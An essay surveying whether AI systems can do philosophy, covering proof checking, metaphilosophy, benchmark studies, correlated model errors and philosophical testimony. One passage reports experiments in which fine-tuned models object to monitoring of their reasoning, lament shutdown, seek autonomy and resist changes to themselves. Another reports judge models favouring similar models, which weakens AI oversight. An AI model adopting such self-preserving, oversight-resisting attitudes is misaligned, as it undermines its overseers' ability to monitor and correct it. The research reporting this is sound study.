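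A computer can settle whether a proof is valid, but someone still has to confirm that the theorem proved is the one announced. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) call this the hard question in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. In a statement of 3 November, they described the committee's task as checking that the definitions and problem statements in the Lean code match the standard ones. They later reported that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee had to write stronger tests, which the proof passed.

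A similar gap appeared in the Navier–Stokes result. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably solves the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs.

Woit disputes whether even the verified Yang–Mills theorem answers the question. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he points out that the official statement excludes "weak existence" unless the solver also establishes further properties of the theory, and argues that weak existence is all OpenAI proved. Witten, by contrast, called the proof a very important milestone. Their disagreement resembles a philosophical one but is much easier to resolve, because the prize's organisers specified in advance what counts as a solution.

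| What needs checking | In mathematics | In philosophy |
|---|---|---|
| Does the conclusion follow from the premises? | A program checks every step | A program can do the same for an argument written in logical symbols |
| Does the conclusion answer the question people asked? | Experts compare definitions, usually with success | The meaning of words such as "free" is often part of the dispute |
| Are the premises true? | Most mathematicians accept the same axioms and work from them | Opponents usually disagree about exactly this |

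Checkers can therefore remove the errors in the first row, as they did for Gödel's argument about God, but most disagreement in philosophy falls in the other two rows.

### Wei Dai's account

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), the computer engineer Wei Dai starts from the idea that philosophy is what people do when they face a confusing question and have no established method for answering it. He suggests that philosophy may be able to solve almost any problem, but that it is very slow.

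Dai compares this process to a theoretical machine that Jürgen Schmidhuber described. An ordinary Turing machine, which is an idealised computer, prints an answer and stops, so you know when it has finished. Schmidhuber's general Turing machine can change what it has printed. It counts as solving a problem if it changes its answer only a finite number of times and the final answer is correct, even if it runs forever.

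A simple machine of this kind answers whether a given computer program will ever stop. It prints "no" and then runs the program. If the program stops, the machine changes its answer to "yes". Its final answer is always right, and it changes its answer at most once. But if the program runs forever, the machine's answer is right from the start, and nobody will ever be able to tell by watching.

Dai thinks philosophy is a lot like this. People keep revising their views in response to new arguments, and even if they reach the truth, they get no sign that they have finished revising.

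He makes the same point by comparing philosophy to a debate. In mathematics, one side can settle a dispute by producing a proof, perhaps after another round or two of finding and repairing flaws. He likens this to the problems that computer scientists call NP, whose solutions may be hard to find but are quick to check, like a completed sudoku. A philosophical debate may have no fixed number of rounds after which it must end.

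This picture implies that speed helps less than one might hope, though it does help. Suppose nobody knows how often a new round of argument overturns an answer, and every rate seems equally likely at the start. If an answer has survived n rounds, its chance of surviving m more is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 99 rounds of reasoning that leave an answer unchanged, the chance that the next round overturns it is about 1%, but the chance that it survives another 900 is 10%. A much faster reasoner that had been through 9,999 such rounds could put the chance of surviving another 900 at 92%. It could become very confident without ever being sure that it had finished. The calculation assumes that later rounds resemble earlier ones. This may be too pessimistic if good arguments eventually run out, and too optimistic if a reasoner keeps repeating the same few kinds of argument.

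Dai also explains why it would be hard to teach a machine philosophy by having it learn from philosophers. He divides philosophical reasoning into three parts:

- **A: proposing.** The reasoner thinks of new ideas, arguments and objections.
- **B: evaluating.** The reasoner judges the ideas and arguments already available.
- **C: updating.** Past arguments change the reasoner's own hidden state, and so change how the reasoner does A and B from then on.

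Gettier's cases are an example of all three. Gettier thought of the cases (A), and other philosophers judged that they refuted a theory of knowledge (B). Those philosophers then tested new theories against cases of lucky belief and invented many more such cases (C). Journals published the arguments, but the change in how people thought was not visible.

Machine learning might capture B fairly well, because people can label many arguments as good or bad. A system could then search for the arguments that score highest. Dai thinks this might work but sees no reason for confidence, especially in the long run. The search may find arguments that exploit errors in the learned model of B. Important new ideas are too rare to provide enough examples for learning A, and developers cannot observe the hidden state that C changes. So even a model that matched present philosophers' verdicts might, after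 long reflection, reach different answers than they would.

A reader responded that researchers could keep improving models of philosophical reasoning and test them against human reasoning the models had not seen. Dai answered that the models might fail on whole classes of problems that nobody would think to test because nobody had yet recognised them.

Wei Dai would rather have people understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and then build that understanding into a machine. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), he adds that this might let an AI system tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones. He fears that developers will instead put most of their money into technical ability, because customers want it more, and that AI will widen the gap between technology and philosophy. One reader suspected the opposite, reasoning that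 animals have some technical skill but no philosophy, so humans are "just barely" capable of philosophy and there may be more room for improvement there, though the reader called these intuitions fragile.

### The case that AI can do philosophy anyway

In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), a guest post for Forethought, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog accepts that philosophical answers are generally impossible to verify but is still fairly hopeful. The blogger estimates about a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. This estimate is a judgement rather than a calculation, and it has no timeframe. Even if AI systems fail at this, the blogger thinks they will likely come closer to the right answers than humans do.

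The main argument is that people already know many things they cannot verify. You know that the universe did not begin five minutes ago with false signs of age, and that stars continue to exist after they have moved too far away to see. The argument also includes philosophical examples, such as the falsity of average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by the average welfare of their members. Evolution did not select people for philosophical ability, but it gave them a general ability to reason that also works for philosophy. Developers will aim at good thinking more directly than evolution did, so they should be able to do better.

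Some of these examples are stronger than others. A reader of the Forethought post objected that people believe in the unseen stars because of physics, which rests on a great deal of observation. According to physics, the edge of the visible universe depends on how fast things recede from us and how fast light travels, and our position is not special. Believing in those stars extends a well-tested theory beyond the region where people tested it. No comparable theory covers average utilitarianism, and philosophers would dispute several of the author's other examples of knowledge.

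The author gives two further reasons for hope. Philosophy requires few experiments, so progress could be quick once AI systems are good at it. A world with superintelligent AI would also have an enormous amount of intellectual labour to devote to designing better methods, though finding such a method might itself require answering questions whose answers nobody can check.

Perhaps any system with enough general intelligence will be good at philosophy without a special method. But the author acknowledges that reasoning might only make a system's beliefs more consistent, so a system with bad starting points would remain wrong. The author expects at least a system that resembles an extremely sharp human philosopher. Such systems would probably disagree with one another about as much as sharp human philosophers do.

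### Each generation grades the next

One of the post's two detailed plans is an "escalating ladder". It needs human philosophers to act as the first graders, and an AI system that developers can adjust in response to grades. Then:

1. The philosophers design tests and grade the system on its philosophical skill, judging the quality of its reasoning and not whether they agree with its conclusions.
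2. Developers adjust the system until it is somewhat better than most human philosophers.
3. That system grades the next one, which developers adjust in the same way.
4. The process repeats, with each generation grading a slightly better successor.

The author would run several such ladders and put most trust in the answers they share.

The plan depends on the claim that people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce. The author's example is that it is easier to see that Derek Parfit is doing very good philosophy than to do philosophy as well as he did. One reader asked why anyone should think the claim is true in general. It seems true of much human work, since many people can enjoy novels they could not write. But nobody can test it beyond the level of present philosophers without an independent verdict on which philosophy is better, and the ladder is needed because there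 is no such verdict.

The author admits that the plan might fail in two ways. At some level of skill, the ability to recognise good philosophy might no longer exceed the ability to do it. Or skill might not determine the answer, so an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian would be equally good philosophers. The plan could then produce ever better Kantians or ever better utilitarians, depending on where it started. The author replies that enough competence in biology lets people see that evolution is true, and that something similar may hold in ethics. However, biologists reached that competence with the help of fossils and breeding experiments.

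Errors could also build up. Suppose each generation has a 90% chance of choosing a successor that reasons better rather than one that is merely more persuasive. The chance of ten good choices in a row is then 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A later generation might notice an earlier mistake, but it would have learned its standards from the generation that made the mistake. Developers who train systems to do mathematics avoid this problem because the same proof checker tests every generation.

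### Choosing methods where answers can be checked

The author thinks the most promising plan is Carl Shulman's, which does not start from anyone's judgement of philosophical skill. It requires many superintelligent AI systems, each following a different "epistemic constitution", or general policy for forming beliefs. The constitutions might differ in how much weight they give to intuitions, whether they favour intuitions about particular cases or general principles, how they balance simplicity against fit with the data, and how they extend evidence from observable matters to unobservable ones.

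The developers would then test all the systems on checkable questions in mathematics, physical science and forecasting. The constitutions that did best on these tests would be the ones to trust on questions nobody can check, including philosophical ones. The developers could also combine answers from several of the best, so that the peculiarities of any one constitution would matter less.

The plan benefits from a large supply of checkable questions. If one method is right 90% of the time and another 91%, testing each on about 7,000 questions would show the difference fairly reliably. But as the author concedes, methods that work well on checkable questions may work poorly on the rest. Scientists may succeed mainly by finding simple theories that fit their data, while success in ethics may depend on starting with the right intuitions.

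Suppose a constitution consists of six yes-or-no choices, which gives 64 possible constitutions. If only four of the choices affect performance on checkable questions, testing can narrow the 64 to four that tie for best. If the other two choices concern how far to trust moral intuitions about particular cases, those four constitutions could answer moral questions in four different ways, and further tests in physics would not help to choose between them.

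The author replied that if even this plan cannot make AI good at philosophy, it is hard to see what could assure us that its answers were right. A reader objected that this gave up too soon, because people can also use careful reasoning to adjust for the differences between the two kinds of question. The author then suggested adding philosophical questions whose answers people are already confident of, but such questions are scarce. With only fifty, a method that is right 90% of the time could be clearly distinguished only from methods that are right about 75% of the time or less.

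The reader wanted more than a longer list of right answers, since people can also ask whether the norms a system follows are plausible in themselves. The reader added that treating those judgements as further right answers would leave open what method should decide which answers count as right. Whoever drew up the list would have to settle part of the dispute over method before the test began. A moral realist and an anti-realist, for instance, might not agree whether the list should include moral questions.

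### If philosophy is an ordinary science

These plans assume that philosophy needs special treatment. Timothy Williamson, a former Wykeham Professor of Logic at Oxford, thinks it differs from the sciences no more than they differ from one another. He considers philosophy a science but, like mathematics, not a natural one. In his view, its methods overlap heavily with those of other sciences, and it advances more through small contributions by thousands of people than through the visions of a few. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a post from April 2026, discusses what this would mean for AI.

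If so, AI systems that can automate the natural and formal sciences could also automate philosophy. If progress comes in small steps, many copies of a system could work on different steps at once. The post's author nevertheless thinks, without much confidence, that Dai is more likely to be right, and quotes his remark that people understand how science works much better than how philosophy works. Dai thinks it would be suspicious if the same AI methods happened to work equally well for both.

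One respondent to the post makes this objection more concrete. Mathematicians have logic and set theory, which define precisely what a proof is. Science has Solomonoff induction, an idealised rule that considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to simpler ones. Neither is perfect, but philosophers have nothing remotely like them. The respondent asks why our understanding of philosophy lags so far behind if it is just another science.

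Other readers offered explanations. One thought that philosophers can easily get stuck with a wrong answer because contradictions are harder to notice than in mathematics and reality "doesn't push back". Another pointed out that geometers fix a definition of points and lines and then get on with their work, whereas philosophers have to use concepts to study how people form them. The post's author replied that every science uses words and concepts, and that philosophy differs in degree at most.

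AI's success in mathematics does little to show whether Williamson or Dai is right, because mathematicians have proof checkers and most scientists do not. A closer comparison would be with a science whose evidence is indirect and slow to gather, such as the study of human origins. If AI systems settled long-running disputes in such fields while philosophers and the AI systems they use remained divided, Williamson would have to explain the difference.

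## What agreement among AI systems would show

If the leading AI systems of five companies all came to give the same answer about free will, the agreement might come from their training, because the companies use many of the same books and reward similar kinds of reply. It might therefore be weaker evidence than five laboratories independently reporting the same measurement. Agreement might even arise where there is no fact to find, as moral agreement among humans can. To judge how strongly it supported the answer, we would need to know how good the systems are at philosophy and how independent they are of one another.

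### Blind ratings of AI philosophy

Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, followed 16 Chinese-speaking philosophers, from undergraduates to professors, for three years. Each year the group wrote questions they thought would best separate human answers from machine ones. Eleven philosophy professors outside the group each answered one randomly chosen question, and an OpenAI model answered all the questions. The group then rated the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities without knowing who wrote them.

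| Year | Model | Average score, AI answers | Average score, professors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

In 2025 the AI answers scored higher on all six qualities. The lead was largest for coherence (4.7 against 4.0) and smallest for originality (3.8 against 3.6).

In yearly interviews, the same raters grew more doubtful that AI could really do philosophy. One complained that its answers always stay within a given framework and never question it. Meng and colleagues suggest that the rating scheme may have missed what philosophers care about most, including willingness to question premises. But the scheme partly covered such questioning, since it reserved the top depth score for answers that engage deeply with the philosophical tradition or challenge the foundations of the question. The raters gave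 the AI answers 4.1 for depth and the professors' answers 3.7.

The study is small, and the professors' average is based on eleven answers a year. Some of the raters were undergraduates, and Meng and colleagues report no test of whether the differences could be due to chance. The professors may also have put less effort into an anonymous exercise than into their own work.

The scores also do not measure whether an answer is true. In the scoring scheme, "accuracy" means stating concepts correctly. One question asked for a rigorous argument that we have free will. An equally rigorous argument that we do not could have earned the same marks. Two AI systems could therefore contradict each other and both get top scores.

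### How well models judge arguments

Philosophers also have to recognise bad arguments. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) collected 951 short critiques of positions in ethics, philosophy of mind, decision theory and other subjects, and rated each by hand. They reasoned that people who disagree about whether utilitarianism is true can still often agree on whether a particular objection to it succeeds.

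One position in the collection is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts. Its first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and its second is that all her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique of this argument is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three human raters scored the critique at or near 0 out of 1, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. The second premise introduces the moral claim. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave the critique 0.9.

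Cooper and colleagues measured how often each model ranked critiques of the same position differently from their main human rater, with larger penalties for worse mistakes. Random guessing scored 0.173. Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, scored 0.148, and GPT-5, the best model tested, scored 0.080. Newer and larger models generally did better.

Letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference. Claude Opus 4.1's error fell from 0.090 to 0.086 and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112, and both changes are within the margin of error. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and that the skill does not carry over to philosophy. We would expect this if philosophy suffers from a lack of feedback, although something else in the newer models clearly did carry over.

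The benchmark mostly measures agreement with one person, who rated nearly all the critiques. A model could also raise its score by recognizing style, since most model-written critiques were weak and most long critiques by the human team were strong. The tests predate the systems of 2026.

### Newcomb's problem

The choice in Newcomb's problem is between taking only the closed box, which may hold a million dollars, and also taking the second box with its thousand. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) sets out the two arguments that the philosopher Robert Nozick gave when he published the problem in 1969. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, people who take one box get $900,000 on average, and people who take both get $101,000:

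One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000

Both boxes: 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000

In Newcomb's problem, the money is already in the closed box or it is not, and either way taking both boxes gets you a thousand dollars more.

The first argument reflects evidential decision theory, on which you should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. The second reflects causal decision theory, which counts only what your act brings about. With these sums, evidential decision theory favours one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, points out that predictors with such modest accuracy could exist, and argues that taking both boxes is rational in these realistic cases. He adds that 57 years of debate have produced no consensus.

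In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues released a set of questions for testing AI models on problems like this one. Some ask what a given theory recommends, which has a correct answer. Others ask what one should do or which theory is better, and experts disagree about the answers. The test can therefore show whether models that understand the theories better also favour one of them.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, quote a finding from Anthropic's 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7 that more capable models had more favourable attitudes towards evidential decision theory. They credit Oesterheld and colleagues with finding the trend first. The trend differs from specialist opinion, since most decision theorists would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, whereas evidential decision theory recommends taking only one.

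Some readers doubt that the models are moving toward the evidential theory in particular. The blog post *Opus 4.7 Part 1 The Model Card* discusses a rival, functional decision theory, which says, roughly, to choose as though your choice settled the result of every process that reasons as you do, including the predictor's model of you. Like the evidential theory, it recommends taking one box. A member of the dataset's team replied that the two theories agree on almost every question in the set, so the trend fits either. The post also reports that Opus 4.7 answers no when asked directly whether it endorses evidential decision theory.

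Emery Cooper, who works with Oesterheld, examined the questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully give the evidential answer. Sixteen of them also tested something else, such as whether an assistant must warn a programmer about a flaw. On 13 of the remaining 17, the evidential and functional theories agree, so a preference for the functional theory cannot explain why the model departed from the evidential one. The model seems to lean toward a family of theories without following any of them strictly.

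Better models might have found something that most decision theorists have missed. They might also have read more of the online discussion among people interested in AI, many of whom favour taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Or the evidential argument might suit an AI system better than it suits a person. Kundu and colleagues point out that two AI agents may run on the same model, so one agent can predict the other's choice from its own.

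In one experiment, nine AI models played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When the instructions didn't mention how similar the models were to their partners, eight of the nine defected essentially every time. When the instructions gave a similarity score from 0% to 100%, six of the models went from never cooperating at 0% to always cooperating at 100%.

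The other three behaved differently. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100% similarity. GPT-4o chose more or less at random. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, where it did so 70% of the time, and stopped cooperating at higher scores, a pattern that no version of the evidential argument supports. In a later experiment, the Gemini and Claude models also responded to similarity scores that were pure noise. Some models cooperated much less when the researchers described the score as a measure of difference. A reasoner who understood why it should cooperate with a copy of itself would not be swayed by the wording.

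### What models answer on morality and the world

Researchers have tested AI models on moral dilemmas much more than on the questions in the PhilPapers surveys. One exception is *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025), in which researchers prompted a language model to impersonate each of 535 people who had rated 30 philosophical statements in an earlier survey. This method can show how well a model imitates the spread of human opinion, but not what the model would answer when it isn't impersonating anyone.

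A broader survey, *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), gave eight models 42 forced-choice questions covering 119 positions. The models agreed on about half of the positions, including that human nature is both rational and irrational, that people are equal and interdependent, and that the highest state of consciousness goes beyond the ego. The questionnaire has no human results, so we don't know whether eight people would have agreed more or less. The models' agreement about consciousness is surprising, but it would be odd to treat it as a discovery about consciousness.

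Models tend to agree about moral cases. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) reports that pairs of leading models gave the same verdict 91% of the time, compared with 88% for the human judges. But the models and the humans chose different grounds for their verdicts when they had to pick from a list. Agreement on verdicts is also easier to reach than agreement on the grounds for them. Philosophers, for example, widely agree that early abortion is permissible but disagree about what makes acts right.

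More capable models do not seem to converge on one moral theory. According to *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025), they appeal more to consequences when they must choose between saving one person and saving five, and more to duties and rights when the groups are the same size. Most people would find this sensible, but it does not resolve the dispute between Kantians and consequentialists.

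The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models think more like people. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews work on the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a driverless car should spare. Larger models came close to the average human preference, but they chose it almost every time, while people were divided. Their answers also depended on the language of the question.

By contrast, *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared how much weight models and people give to considerations such as loyalty. Models from every major company moved further from the human pattern as they became more capable, and each company's models had their own pattern. The author calls the results preliminary. Both findings could be true, since the earlier one concerns which person to save and this one concerns the reasons behind a judgement.

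Present models also change their verdicts easily. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 100 dilemmas with and without an added description of the consequences, and its decision changed in 16 of them. People change their answers for similar reasons, as philosophers did when they read the footbridge case before the switch case. But if a model changes its verdicts this often when the consequences are spelled out, we cannot learn much from a vote among several models on one wording of a question.

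### Ten judges or one

Imagine ten judges who consider a yes-or-no question. Each is right 60% of the time, and both answers seem equally likely at the start. If the judges are independent and all ten answer "yes", the odds that they are right are

(0.6 / 0.4)¹⁰ = 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 to 1

If the ten are copies of one judge, the other nine add nothing, and the odds are

0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 to 1

AI systems from different companies are neither copies of one another nor fully independent. To represent this, suppose there is a probability c that something they share, such as an influential book, makes all ten give the same answer, which is right 60% of the time. Otherwise they judge independently. The odds after a unanimous answer are then

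[0.6c + 0.6¹⁰(1 − c)] / [0.4c + 0.4¹⁰(1 − c)]

| Chance that a shared influence decides all ten answers | Odds that a unanimous answer is right | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58 to 1 | 98% |
| 0.1% | 13 to 1 | 93% |
| 1% | 2.9 to 1 | 74% |
| 10% | 1.6 to 1 | 62% |
| 100% | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |

Even a 1% chance of a shared influence removes most of unanimity's value as evidence. Ten independent judges of such modest ability would all agree on only about one question in 160, so when ten judges do all agree, a shared influence is a likely explanation.

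A group of very capable AI systems could provide strong evidence even if the systems were similar. If a single judge is right 95% of the time, its answer alone gives odds of 19 to 1 in favor of that answer, and agreement from nine copies does not weaken that evidence. But we know that a judge is this accurate only if somebody has checked its answers, and nobody can do that for the big philosophical questions.

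The judges might also be worse than chance. If each is right only 40% of the time, perhaps because they all learned from a literature that contains a popular mistake, then ten independent judges who agree are probably wrong, by the same odds of 58 to 1.

### Evidence that models err together

On questions with known answers, researchers can measure how often models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. In one collection, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Random errors would have matched a third of the time, since each question had three wrong options. In another collection, the models' errors matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random errors.

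Models from the same company or with the same design had more errors in common. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their designs and makers differed. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend using a measure that accounts for how often two accurate models agree just because both are right.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports 160 questions, from a test of more than 12,000, that all 37 models got wrong. If the models had guessed, about 23% of them would have chosen the most common wrong answer. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%, so on some questions every model gave the same wrong answer.

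Voting among AI systems helps less when they make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. By comparison, if 15 independent judges were each right 75% of the time, a majority of them would be right on about 98% of yes-or-no questions.

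Some answers counted as shared errors may be correct, because when the official answer to a question is wrong, accurate models will agree on a different one. An examiner can check by looking up the law or redoing the sum. If ten AI systems rejected the majority view on free will, philosophers would have no such way to tell whether the systems had made the same mistake or found the right answer.

Similarity between models also affects how they grade one another. Goel and colleagues had models mark written answers without access to the correct ones, and found that the judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama scored higher, 51% to 41%, on a version of the test with known answers. The bias remained after Goel and colleagues allowed for accuracy.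 This is a problem for the "escalating ladder", in which each generation of AI philosophers grades the next, because a generation might choose the successor that shares its blind spots.

### What post-training changes

Companies decide in post-training how their models will answer contested questions, and small changes at this stage can have large effects. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) summarises an experiment by Chua and colleagues, who further trained models on text in which an AI claims to be conscious. The models then objected to people monitoring their reasoning, expressed sadness about shutdown, said they wanted lasting memory and more autonomy, and claimed to deserve moral consideration, though none of these attitudes appeared in the text. The effect was largest in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and smaller in Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1. The models still cooperated on practical tasks.

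*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports a related experiment in which researchers trained models on 6,000 short dialogues containing statements about the model's identity. After training, some models were more likely to reject changes to themselves and to approve of copying themselves. The researchers did not test whether the models would act on these preferences.

If a modest amount of extra text can make a model claim to be conscious and prefer to go on existing, then its claim is poor evidence that it is conscious. A model's denial is also poor evidence if its developers trained it to deny being conscious. If every company did this, all their models would agree that AI systems have no experiences, but that agreement would be a result of company policy and poor evidence that the models were right.

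Training can also lead models to agree in declining to take a position. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) found that the models reasoned about ethics in broadly similar ways. They regularly stressed that reasonable people disagree, that moral theories reach different conclusions, and that they themselves have no preferences. The paper suggests that post-training probably produced some of this shared style, while the models' knowledge of philosophical theories more likely came from the human writing they were first trained on. If models decline to take sides because of their training, their agreement could be mistaken for independent findings that a question has no answer.

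### Tests that could separate insight from training

Developers could train several equally capable models on different collections of text and reward them for different styles of answer. If all of them still gave the answer that free will is compatible with determinism, similar training would be a less likely explanation for their agreement.

Researchers have tried this only in part. The experiments on consciousness and identity varied the last stage of training, and the models' answers about themselves changed. Comparing models from different companies is a weaker test, because the companies train on much of the same writing. For Newcomb's problem, researchers could leave the online forums where people argue for taking one box out of the training data and see whether more capable models still came to favour it. Doing this with a model as capable as today's best would be expensive, and the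 debate would be hard to remove completely because it has spread through books, lectures and jokes.

Researchers could ask a model trained without Gettier's paper, or anything written about it, whether knowledge is justified true belief. If the model came up with a counterexample, it could not have copied his. Suitable models already exist, though their makers built them mainly to study history or to test forecasts. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents a Polish model of this kind, lists Ranke-4B, a family of models whose training text ends at dates between 1913 and 1946, and TypewriterLM, trained on English text from before 1913. Gettier published his cases in 1963 and Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969, so neither should be in these models' training text.

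The makers of such models have to check that the training data contains no later text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes two checks that use 2,344 historical events. One measures the probability a model assigns to the description of an event together with its year. The other prompts the model to describe the event. A model that can describe an event from after its cutoff date was probably trained on later text.

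A training cutoff does not guarantee that a model has never encountered an idea. In *The Problems of Philosophy*, published in 1912, Russell described a man who correctly believes that the late prime minister's name began with B, but only because he wrongly thinks it was Balfour. Russell denied that this belief was knowledge, and a model trained on English books from before 1913 could have picked up the idea from him. Such models are also small by present standards, so one's failure to find a counterexample would show little about what a stronger model could do. Nobody seems to have given them a philosophical test of this kind.

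Researchers should test whether an AI system's new arguments persuade informed opponents, since some of them should change their minds if the system has found something that philosophers overlooked. Neal, for example, would be a good reader for a new argument for taking one box in Newcomb's problem. But skilful writing can also change minds, so the same system should write an equally polished argument for the other side. If both arguments persuaded their readers equally, the system would have shown only that it is persuasive. The researchers should also ask the readers again a year later, after their colleagues have had time to reply.

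Nobody appears to have run this test on a big question. Cooper and colleagues note that research on the persuasiveness of AI writing has mostly used non-expert readers. Their own project included a small version of the test with people. When two raters scored a critique very differently, they discussed it, and a rater who had overlooked something could add a new score while the old one stayed on record. The same procedure would work with an AI system as one of the parties. Philosophers seldom change their minds about big questions, so even a few lasting changes among well-informed opponents would be worth noticing.

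Researchers can test the procedure that produced an agreed answer by applying it to answerable questions in law, science or mathematics and counting how often it is right. Shulman's proposal to choose among AI systems by their record on checkable questions is an ambitious version of this test.

Researchers have used this test more than the others. On questions of Colombian law, a majority vote among many models did worse than the best single model, so there is little reason to trust such a vote on the existence of God. A good result would be harder to interpret, because a method that works in another field may not work in philosophy. Long reasoning has greatly improved AI systems' results in mathematics, but it barely improved their judgement of philosophical arguments in tests by Cooper and colleagues.

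## Whether people could accept an answer they did not reach

If a more capable reasoner worked out that compatibilism is true and told us so, people might still argue about free will. Compatibilists have defended that view for centuries, and if they are right, that has not been enough to end the dispute. In *Are Philosophers Absurd?*, presented to the Aristotelian Society in January 2026 and published that July, Lewis Ross takes seriously the idea that a group of philosophers can know the answer to a big question while most of their colleagues disagree. Unless people had a reason to believe a machine over the philosophers who disagreed with it, they might treat its correct answer as just one more opinion.

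### Knowing and understanding

A young child can learn from an adult that faulty wiring burned down his house. If he has no idea how wiring could start a fire, he knows the cause but does not understand it. Hannon and Nguyen (2022), in *Understanding philosophy*, borrow this example from Duncan Pritchard. They also cite Alison Hills, who holds that people who understand why something is true can explain it in their own words and work out what to say about similar cases.

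Someone who accepted compatibilism only because a machine gave it as the answer could repeat that answer but could not apply it to new cases. They would have to go back to the machine to find out, for example, whether a man acts freely when a hypnotist has given him his desires.

Hannon and Nguyen argue that philosophy aims mainly at understanding rather than true answers. They point to David Lewis's remark that philosophy hiring committees never argue for candidates because their views are true. On their account, people can understand a subject in several, possibly incompatible ways, even while holding some false beliefs. So two philosophers might understand free will equally well and still disagree about it.

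This may describe what professional philosophers value, but people also want answers for other reasons. Somebody deciding whether to eat fish wants to know whether fish suffer, and a "yes" from a reliable source would be useful even without an explanation. Hannon and Nguyen accept that philosophy can have other aims, sometimes including knowledge.

### Why philosophers distrust testimony

To believe something on testimony is to believe it because someone else asserts it. Allen (2019), in *Should We Believe Philosophical Claims on Testimony?*, observes that it is reasonable to believe an established physicist who tells you black holes exist, but it seems wrong to believe that free will is compatible with determinism only because an eminent philosopher tells you so. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid said that no philosophical opinion should rest on authority. Allen notes that this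 is itself a philosophical opinion, so we cannot accept it on Reid's authority.

Ross thinks this distrust makes the profession look absurd. Philosophers have divided the big questions into ever smaller ones and publish thousands of specialised papers on them, as if they meant to build on one another's results. Yet they mostly will not rely on results they have not judged for themselves. Whether they would also refuse to rely on a machine depends on why they distrust each other's results.

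| Why philosophers distrust testimony | What this implies for a more capable reasoner |
|---|---|
| Experts contradict one another, so it is arbitrary to believe any one of them | People could believe it if they had good evidence that it was more reliable than the experts |
| Philosophers want understanding, which nobody can pass on just by asserting something | People could learn the answer from it but would still lack what philosophers want |
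| Philosophical claims do not aim at truth | Nobody should believe its answer on its word |

Allen tentatively favours the last explanation. He points out that philosophers keep their views despite good counter-arguments and do not regard opponents who do the same as irrational. They also recommend one another's papers for publication. He suspects that many of these disputes arise from differences in philosophical sensibility, which are partly moral and aesthetic. Bertrand Russell, for example, described giving up idealism as escaping from a hothouse onto a windy headland. Allen suggests that philosophers should entertain or accept their theories without believing them.

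Philosophers would probably show the same tolerance if their questions had true answers that were very hard to find. We can infer little from how they treat equals about how they would treat a reasoner that regularly spotted mistakes they had missed. The distrust could fade if disagreement among equals explains it.

Gaultier (2025), in *The Puzzle of Philosophical Testimony and the Place of Understanding in Philosophy*, traces the distrust of philosophical testimony to the central place of understanding in the subject. García (2024), in *The testimony challenge against the possibility of philosophical knowledge*, argues that testimony cannot justify philosophical beliefs at all. Ranalli (2019), in *The puzzle of philosophical testimony*, had already argued that the supposed rules against philosophical beliefs based on testimony are implausible, do not really conflict with those beliefs, or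 are only rules of the discipline. A rule of the last kind is like a teacher's rule that pupils must do their own sums, which gives them no reason to doubt the answers at the back of the book.

Ross defends testimony within limits. He agrees that philosophers should not settle a big question by asking a colleague, since another colleague would probably give a different answer. But people who share assumptions can sensibly rely on one another's findings. If a voting theorist proves a result from axioms that her colleagues accept, they can use it without redoing the proof, just as they build on their own earlier work without rechecking it.

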